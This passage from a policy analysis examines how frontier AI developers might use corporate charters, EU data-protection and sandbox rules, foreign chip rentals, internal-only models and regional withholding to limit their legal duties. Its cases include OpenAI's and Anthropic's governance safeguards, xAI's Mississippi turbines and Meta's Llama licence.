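The most relevant difference between the states for AI may be directors' liability for ignoring danger. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who consciously fail to oversee a risk that is central to the business. The state's courts have let such claims proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose listeria-contaminated products killed three people, and of Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The Boeing case was settled for $237.5 million and a promise to appoint a director with expertise in aviation safety.

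A shareholder in a frontier developer could bring the same kind of claim if the board ignored repeated warnings about a model. This would be harder in Nevada, where directors are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) rates Nevada's liability shield as the broadest of the three states. Moving to Nevada would therefore weaken one existing legal check on safety. That check is already uncertain, because Delaware's standard is also difficult to meet and any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed.

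The other checks depend on what each developer has put in its charter. Anthropic and the operating company of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware lets only shareholders enforce that balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020, a public benefit corporation can also become an ordinary Delaware company by a simple majority vote, unless its charter requires more.

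xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how easily the status can disappear. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation and had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for departing from its charitable mission. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. Its decision to give up benefit status did not require a new home state.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

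OpenAI's commitments have stronger legal backing because its parent is a charity. In 2024 OpenAI planned to convert the business into a public benefit corporation and end the non-profit's control. According to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who opposed the plan, the December 2024 version would have left a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because both states supervise charities, and each spent about a year reviewing the proposal.

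OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the operating company in the recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which Attorney General Kathy Jennings agreed not to object. The non-profit alone appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. Those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the operating company's board.

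The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has similar terms and adds regular meetings with that office. It allows disputes to go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own right to appoint directors or a move of either headquarters out of California.

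The memorandum does not mention reincorporation, so if OpenAI's operating company reincorporated in Nevada with an identical charter and kept its headquarters in San Francisco, it could argue that it owed California no notice. Delaware's conditions are broader, since they require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The non-profit could also stop the move by replacing the directors who proposed it. The agreements therefore protect well against a move that the non-profit opposes, but much less against one that both boards want.

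After such a move, Nevada courts would interpret the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. The memorandum ties that rule to Section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, which lets a charter alter the board's usual powers. Nevada also allows charters to limit a board, but it has far less case law on such clauses. The safety committee's power to block releases would be more secure, because it also rests on a contract between the non-profit and the operating company, which would still bind the company after it changed state.

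Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in this case are "all of humanity", and might lose that role if the non-profit itself moved to another state. California's Attorney General would keep the same role, because California law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, and that activity is much harder to move than a charter.

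Critics doubt that the conditions will matter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. None of the conditions requires the safety committee to use its power. Still, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, and no shareholder vote can remove that right.

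### Anthropic's trust

No attorney general has similar conditions to enforce against Anthropic, which has no charitable parent. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock-market listing, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Another share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. That share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

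Both shares exist under the Delaware charter, so a new charter in Texas or Nevada would have to recreate them. A conversion normally needs approval from the board, where the trust's directors could refuse it, and then from shareholders, where the founders could block it. Neither group should therefore be able to move Anthropic against the other's wishes, if the trust has filled its board seats.

The trust is more exposed to changes inside Delaware. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written before the listing, loops (2026) found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, but noted that the trust's agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the charter alone how secure the trust's power is.

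A move out of Delaware would affect these safeguards as follows:

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Effect of moving the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the state safety laws | Size and activity | None |
| Shareholder suits over ignored dangers | Delaware case law | Much harder in Nevada; depends on the company's ownership threshold in Texas |
| OpenAI directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety | Delaware charter | Survives if the new charter repeats it, under new judges |
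| OpenAI safety committee's power to halt releases | Contract and agreements with two attorneys general | Little |
| California's supervision of OpenAI's non-profit | Assets and activity in California | None |
| Anthropic trust's right to elect most directors | Delaware charter | Survives only if the new charter recreates it |

### Choosing a data protection authority in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one law for the whole EU, but companies have some choice over who enforces it. Under its "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. Google, Meta, TikTok and many others have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases.

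The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

Ireland was slow to use its powers. In March 2021 the European Parliament complained that cases referred to Ireland in 2018 had not reached a draft decision. When Ireland did decide cases, other authorities often forced it to impose larger fines. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but after a vote by the European Data Protection Board in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In July 2022 it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of European users' data to the United States. The Board required one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under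 the GDPR at that point.

Ireland had imposed about €4 billion in fines by the end of 2025, so a company that chose it for lenient penalties would not have got them. Companies mostly gained time, because they could continue a disputed practice for years while a case was open. For a company that releases a new model every few months, that delay could matter more than the eventual fine.

AI developers have already chosen home states in the EU. When ChatGPT spread across Europe in 2023, OpenAI had no establishment there, so any national data protection authority could act against it. Italy's did so within months. In February 2024 OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data, and Italy's authority later passed its file to Ireland's to deal with any continuing infringements. But Ireland's authority has also acted on AI. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from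 training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the data in question.

The GDPR also has something like the European Central Bank's substance requirement. In a February 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If executives in San Francisco make the decisions, the one-stop shop does not apply, and the company must deal with every national authority separately. This gives a developer a reason to put decision-makers in Dublin, and gives an authority that distrusts Ireland's regulator grounds for challenging an arrangement that exists only on paper.

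An Irish address brings no similar advantage under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises those centrally.

### Shopping among AI sandboxes

The AI Act leaves national authorities in charge of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Act as adopted in 2024 required every member state to have one by 2 August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which developers apply wherever they expect the easiest treatment. Countries have a reason to encourage this because they hope sandboxes will attract AI businesses. Studies of financial technology have linked opening a sandbox to more venture investment.

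A lenient sandbox cannot offer much, because it cannot waive the AI Act. Other laws also continue to apply, with a narrow exception to data protection law for some public-interest projects. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from fines under the Act, but they remain liable for harm to others. At the end they receive a report on what they tested. The bodies that check high-risk systems must take the report into account favourably, but unlike following an official European standard, it does not create a legal presumption that the system complies.

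The warning is also a forecast, since Ahern found only Spain's sandbox in operation as of June 2025, with 12 projects chosen from 44 applications, and developers could not yet choose between sandboxes. The risk is that two countries will interpret the same duty differently and that companies will rely on the looser interpretation across the single market. The Act tries to reduce this risk by having the Commission write common rules, under which taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect everywhere. That should help with paperwork, but it could also make a weak authority's report as valuable as a strict one's.

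Sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. A frontier developer could take a product built on its model to the most welcoming country, but the Commission would still supervise the model.

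## Moving training and hosting across a border

A developer can reincorporate in Nevada without moving its chips or engineers. Moving training or hosting costs far more, though some stages of developing and deploying a model are much easier to move than others.

### What ties training to a place

Electricity is often the tightest constraint. A frontier training run can need hundreds of megawatts because it keeps a very large number of chips running at once, on one site or a few sites with fast links between them. New grid connections can take years, so developers go where power is available or build their own plants.

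Chips also make training hard to move. Developers order chips or cloud capacity long in advance and cannot quickly find a spare cluster of the same size elsewhere. Sending advanced chips abroad can require an American export licence. Each new site needs its own guards, vetted staff and protected network, because unreleased weights are worth stealing.

Researchers in San Francisco can direct a training run in Tennessee, so they don't need to live near the chips. But researchers are hard to replace, and many would not follow their employer to another country. Their location also matters under New York's RAISE Act. A developer with all its chips in Texas would not be exempt if some of its researchers worked on its models in Manhattan.

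Finished weights are easy to move. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Hosting is nearly as easy to move, because a developer can spread customers' requests over many smaller clusters. A developer that already rents servers in several regions and has spare capacity can redirect requests within minutes. A safety rule that applied only where a model was hosted would therefore be easy to avoid, and none of the four AI laws relies on hosting alone.

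### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

The closest case within the United States is a dispute over air permits, not model safety. Elon Musk's xAI has data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, beside the Mississippi state line. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company, and its *Complaint* (2026) describes a project there that involves companies and sites in six states. xAI is chartered in Nevada and has its main office in California. Its subsidiary MZX Tech, chartered in Wyoming with an office in Texas, owns a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers the Colossus 2 data centre about a mile away in Tennessee.

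Each of the two states writes its own plan under the federal Clean Air Act, and the plan must be at least as strict as the federal template, according to a brief by Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing the NAACP. Mississippi requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of air pollution. A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year also needs a permit that requires the best available pollution controls. The state's rules list fifteen exemptions, one for mobile sources. The NAACP says this exemption is for vehicles and similar machines that pollute while moving, and no exemption covers temporary use.

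In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department issues the permits. More than 30 temporary turbines ran at the first data centre, Colossus 1, under a 364-day provision, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, and the county's air pollution board voted six to one to uphold it that December.

Also in July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's Department of Environmental Quality that it believed it could run turbines in Southaven without permits. The department agreed four days later, reasoning that the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. By December, xAI had 27 turbines there. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run. But Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that thermal images taken after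 the ruling showed 15 unpermitted turbines operating in Southaven.

Mississippi granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines, which numbered 69 by the time of the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* with MZX Tech that July. News From The States reported that the order let 13 of them run past the exemption's 12-month limit. xAI agreed to remove all 69 by July 2027.

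| | Memphis, Tennessee (Colossus 1) | Southaven, Mississippi (for Colossus 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines | 35 by March 2025, according to the NAACP | 27 by December 2025; 69 by July 2026 |
| Reason for running them without a permit | 364-day provision | On trailers, and on site for less than 12 months |
| Permit for permanent turbines | July 2025, for 15 | March 2026, for 41 |
| Annual limit on nitrogen oxides under that permit | 87 tons | 423 tons |
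| Challenges | Appeal failed in December 2025 | Appeal against the permit; federal lawsuit over the temporary turbines |

The two permits are about equally strict, each allowing about 0.35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt of capacity. The Memphis turbines have a capacity of about 247 megawatts and the permanent Southaven plant 1,200. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines in Southaven, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit 1,700 tons, or about 3.4 tons per megawatt. xAI therefore gained far more from the exemption for temporary turbines than from any difference between the two states' permits. It had already used a similar exemption in Memphis, so the case is weak evidence that it crossed the state line to find lighter rules.

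The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026, asking the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the federal Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, citing national security. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supported xAI, pointing to the company's $20 billion investment in the state, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

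On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but held that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it did have that power.

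On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. The court had postponed an August hearing on whether to halt the turbines while the case proceeded, according to the investor site Webull.

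xAI told the regulator about the turbines, so it did not hide the facts, as a company usually does in evasion. But if Brown's reading stands, this was not lawful arbitrage either, because the exemption never applied. By then xAI had had more than a year's use of the plant. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is about $45 million, which a developer might gladly pay to release a model weeks earlier.

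A state that hosts an AI company's data centres has a reason to interpret its rules in the company's favour, much as bank examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high. In Mississippi, residents' groups could ask a federal judge to overrule the regulator's interpretation. Only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so residents could not enforce it themselves if that office interpreted it leniently.

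### Chinese developers and rented chips in Southeast Asia

American export controls are the closest case for training itself. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia generally needs a licence to buy the chips. But a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to a developer in China, because the restrictions depended on the chips' location and owner, which renting did not change.

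The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the finished model home. That November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, mainly on capacity leased from non-Chinese operators. The Journal also reported that month that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Because these reports cover individual deals, they do not give a total, and some rely on unnamed sources.

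A rough calculation shows how these clusters compare with the thresholds in the AI laws. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that, 2,300 chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but well below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. At the same rate, 36,000 chips would pass the American threshold in about 32 days.

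The American response has been uneven. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply. At the same time, the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial models. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, which helps against smuggling but does not affect chip rentals.

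In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which needed the Senate's approval to become law. It would let the government control remote use of a chip the way it controls the chip's export. Controls could then depend on who used a chip as well as where it was.

Renting chips abroad was regulatory arbitrage where it complied with the export rules, while smuggling them into China would be evasion. The Chinese developers had a much stronger reason to move training than a developer facing SB 53 does, because they gained access to chips they could not buy at home. They also did not need to relocate their research staff. The case shows that a company can train a large model in another country if someone there already has the chips and power, but it is poor evidence that an American developer would do so to avoid publishing a safety framework.

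### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily block a departure and probably would. To escape the American government's control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it kept relying on American cloud companies, the government could still enforce restrictions through them.

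The president controls which goods need an export licence, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even if it sells nothing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president can use both powers without a new vote in Congress. Redwood Research adds that a secret move would be nearly impossible, because smugglers usually handle a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions. A company that left its chips behind would have trouble replacing them, since chip makers depend on American equipment and software. It would also lose access to American banks and investors.

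Critics reply that the government has let Nvidia sell chips to China and American companies build data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research considers this only weak evidence that the government would let a developer leave. Chip sales bring profits to American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits with it, and the government could not easily make it come back.

Another objection is that a developer could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. That might work for a company with a modest aim, such as coming under a different company law, but Washington would keep the leverage that Redwood Research describes, and the move would not help the developer avoid the four AI safety laws.

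The argument is weaker for people and weights than for chips. Staff can resign and join or start a company abroad, as former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers did when they founded the French developer Mistral. Because the Trump administration dropped the 2025 rule on weights, the government might have to rely on the emergency powers law to block their transfer. That law exempts "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption covers weights too.

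A slow departure would also be harder to stop than a sudden one. A developer could put each new generation of chips in another country and let its American data centres age, and after several years it would have little of value left in the United States to move. Redwood Research expects the government to resist this as well, but each new foreign site would look like ordinary expansion. Redwood's conclusion is convincing for a sudden departure, but any prediction about a gradual one depends on what several future presidents would do.

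Export controls do not apply between states, and neither the president nor California's governor has a comparable power to stop a developer from moving its chips and researchers from California to Texas. Redwood Research infers that developers cannot use a threat to leave the country to bargain against regulation. A threat to leave a state remains credible, however, and a legislature that fears losing jobs and tax revenue may soften a bill in response. Such a threat would be most effective against a rule that delayed only models trained in the state.

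### Models used only inside the company

A developer might keep its strongest model for its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model. A law that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover this use.

SB 53 covers much of developers' internal use of their models through the framework it requires of large developers and the summaries of risk from internal use that they send the state. Developers must also report critical safety incidents involving unreleased models. But they don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays in-house, so the public might never learn that it exists.

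The RAISE Act imposes similar duties, but only for models with some link to New York. If a developer trained a model in Texas and only its Texas staff used it, the Act would probably not cover that model, even if the company sold other models in New York. If the developer's engineers in Manhattan used the model every day, the state could argue that the model was operating in New York.

The EU AI Act leaves the widest gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under a recital, a provider that builds its own model into a product it sells counts as having placed the model on the market. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises the company's meetings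 clearly fits this exception, but one that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might not, because the company could hardly provide the chatbot without it.

A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU can have duties before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. If it then decides to keep the model in-house, it could argue that the Act no longer applies.

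The table shows how the laws would treat a frontier model that a large developer trained in Texas:

| Who uses the model | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas staff only | Framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Texas staff and engineers in New York | Same | Probably covered as operating in the state | Not covered |
| Texas staff, to write a product sold in the EU | Same | Probably not covered | Unsettled |
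| Customers in New York and the EU | Same, plus a transparency report | Fully covered | Fully covered |

The states' revenue test creates another gap. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would need no framework or reports on internal use, however powerful its model was, unless it had a large affiliate. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, said at its launch that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. If a laboratory of that kind passed the computing threshold, it would have only the lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents.

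Even where the duties apply, regulators depend heavily on what the developer tells them. No customer or outside researcher can test a model that never leaves the company, and the internal-risk summaries describe the developer's own assessments. From 2028, the annual audit in Illinois will give an outsider some access, because it will cover the framework's commitments on internal use.

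## Withholding a model from part of the market

A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up all revenue from selling it, but one that withholds the model only from markets with strict rules can keep most of that revenue. If a law applies to a model because it is sold in that market, withholding it there avoids the law without moving any chips or staff. Moving them would not avoid the law if sales there continued.

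### Laws that follow the customer

Suppose a developer in Texas uses servers in Finland to answer requests from a law firm in Lyon. If it moves that work to servers in Texas, it still has a customer in the EU. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by ETO AGORA, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* says that placing a model on the market means first making it available there, so the duties begin with the first EU customer.

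Another clause covers foreign companies "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies to AI systems but not to the models inside them. If a recruiter in Texas ranked candidates with an AI tool and emailed the ranking to an employer in Lyon, the recruiter could have duties under the Act without selling any software in Europe. The ranking alone would not create duties for the underlying model's developer. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of international AI rules, describes the test as whether the results affect EU citizens, but the Act refers to the place of use, regardless of the citizenship of the people affected.

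The RAISE Act covers any frontier model "deployed" even partly in New York, so a Paris developer above the thresholds would come under it by signing one corporate customer in Manhattan. SB 53 has no geographic condition, so a developer that stopped selling to Californians would still be a frontier developer, and its revenue from elsewhere would still count towards the $500 million threshold.

The table shows how four steps would affect a large developer's duties for a new frontier model:

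| Step | EU AI Act | RAISE Act | SB 53, as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves servers out of the territory but keeps selling there | Duties remain | Duties remain | Duties remain |
| Sells there with one feature removed | Duties remain | Duties remain | Duties remain |
| Stops selling there but keeps researchers there | Generally no duties | Duties remain | Duties remain |
| Stops selling there and moves all work out | Generally no duties | No duties | Duties remain |

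The EU entries include the word "generally" because a developer might use the withheld model to provide another product that it sells in Europe. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

### How developers hold models back

The mildest way to withhold a model is to delay its release. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Europeans got the web version 71 days later than Americans, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Software developers in the EU could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to Americans on 9 December 2024 and to users in the EU and the UK 81 days later. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it did not make it available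 in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Delaying a release can make financial sense if it gives lawyers time to reduce the risk of a fine. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, and a 71-day delay loses it a tenth of its EU sales for that period. The delay costs about $195 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or $2 billion here, so the delay pays if it cuts the chance of a maximum fine by at least ten percentage points.

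A developer can also release a reduced version. Meta did this in March 2025, when it brought the Meta AI assistant to 41 European countries after a long dispute with privacy authorities. McKay reports in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* that Europeans got only a chat function in six languages, and that Meta had not trained the assistant on data from EU users.

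Meta used licence terms to withhold open-weight models from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release future multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* attributes the decision to European regulators' warning that Meta might be breaking privacy law by training on Facebook data. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave no rights in the multimodal models to people living in the EU or to "a company with a principal place of business in" it, according to the text reproduced in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. The text-only models remained available. All the Llama 4 models were multimodal, so the same clause excluded European companies from the whole family, as ioplus' *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reported in April 2025.

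The clause applied to companies based in the EU but exempted end users of products containing the models. Meta added in its guidance that companies based outside the EU could sell such products inside it, and that their employees living in the EU could use the models at work. A start-up in Toronto could therefore sell Berliners an assistant built on Llama 4 that a Berlin start-up could not lawfully build.

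Developers can also impose the same exclusion technically, by blocking users based on location. Durner found that the Hugging Face pages for the Llama 3.2 multimodal models refused downloads from the EU. Location blocking works tolerably well because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, but nationality is much harder to check. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, according to GovAI. Anthropic shut off all access because it could not reliably apply a restriction on foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

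A developer that sells a model only through a partner, such as a European cloud company, can leave contracts and customer support to the partner, but the developer is still the model's provider and keeps a provider's duties.

### How access returns

A gateway company holds its own account with a developer and passes its customers' requests through that account. Opper, for example, resells Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and describes the service as global, with no fixed region. This is not improper, but a developer that wanted to keep a model out of one territory would have to make every gateway check where its customers are.

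Large cloud platforms raise a similar problem. Amazon's customers can limit the processing of a request to one region or one continent, or allow it anywhere in the world, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. If a developer withheld a model from European accounts, a multinational could open an account through its American subsidiary and pass the answers to its staff in Lyon.

Individuals can get around a regional block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server in another country. Developers can also check phone numbers and payment cards, but these checks turn away genuine travellers too. Developers cannot easily count the people who get through, because a successful VPN user looks like a local customer.

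If a developer leaves a territory where a million people used its model, and 200,000 of them return through VPNs and resellers, the leakage rate is 20%. The developer may have no duties to these users under local law, since it has tried to keep them out. Under the EU's general product rules, an online offer counts as made on the EU market if it targets users there. By the same logic, a developer that blocked European addresses would probably not be placing its model on the EU market just because a few people got round the block. That argument would be weaker if the developer knowingly billed thousands of customers in France.

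Weights are the hardest to hold back because a location check works only at the download. Anyone who passes the check can then copy the file to another website or to a server in Lyon. The licence would still forbid that use, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the user and sue. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that open weights can run without guardrails and that European companies depend on two American platforms, GitHub and Hugging Face, to get them. Blocking European downloads on those platforms would therefore stop many ordinary users but few determined ones.

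### When another company builds on an excluded model

The Commission's guidelines cover cases where a developer excludes the EU but a customer sells there anyway. Suppose a Texas developer licenses a model to a software company in Toronto, which builds it into an assistant for European accountants. If the contract does not mention the EU, the developer is the provider of the model and the Toronto company is the provider of the assistant. If the contract clearly excludes use in the EU, the Toronto company becomes the provider of both, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The other way to become a provider of the model is to modify it heavily.

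The Toronto company would then owe all the duties for the model, but it probably could not carry them out properly, because it did not train the model and may never have seen the weights. If it sells the assistant anyway, it breaches both its contract and the AI Act.

The exclusion also changes the maximum fine. If the Toronto company has revenue of €20 million, its maximum is €15 million, whereas the developer's would have been about $1.5 billion. A developer could exploit this difference on paper, as the banks did when they deleted guarantees, by writing an exclusion into its contracts and then ignoring every breach. The Commission could reply that an exclusion nobody enforces is not clear.

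Meta's Llama clause would probably fail the test. It excluded European companies, but Meta's guidance expressly allowed others to sell products containing the models in the EU. Under the guidelines, Meta would therefore remain the provider of a Llama 4 model in the Toronto company's assistant. Meta released Llama 4 before the duties began on 2 August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

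### Privacy, competition and safety rules as causes

GovAI examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to their US release, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Judging by the percentages, the 68 cases count a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places.

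Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of delays, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or video met more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This finding offers limited reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers thought enforcement might create barriers later.

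The UK provides a rough check because it kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its 7% rate suggests that data protection could account for more than half of the EU's 11%. GovAI attributes the remaining gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. GovAI's classification relies on public sources, including companies' own statements, and a company lobbying for looser rules has a reason to blame the current rules for its delays.

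Competition law plays a smaller part. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, among the reasons companies most often give. The clearest example is Apple, which does not compete at the AI frontier. In June 2024 it withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the Act's requirement that its products work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

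Delays have become less common. GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier for Europeans. In June, for instance, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States. Consumer products can still arrive late. Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), and in the EU on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). The 90-day gap may reflect AI Act enforcement, but privacy reviews, translation or ordinary commercial planning could also explain it.

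### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers that sell in the EU can choose how to show that they comply with the AI Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the code of practice. A later version of the European Commission's list names 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it.

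xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it supported AI safety. It objected to other parts of the code, particularly the copyright provisions, which it called overreach. If xAI had been looking for lighter safety rules, it would have refused the chapter that it signed. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

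A developer that refuses to sign the EU code of practice is still subject to the AI Act and may face closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that Europe was on the wrong path. Yet Meta has published the summary of training content that the Act requires for its Muse Spark model, and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed that summary in July 2026 (*Muse Spark*, 2026).

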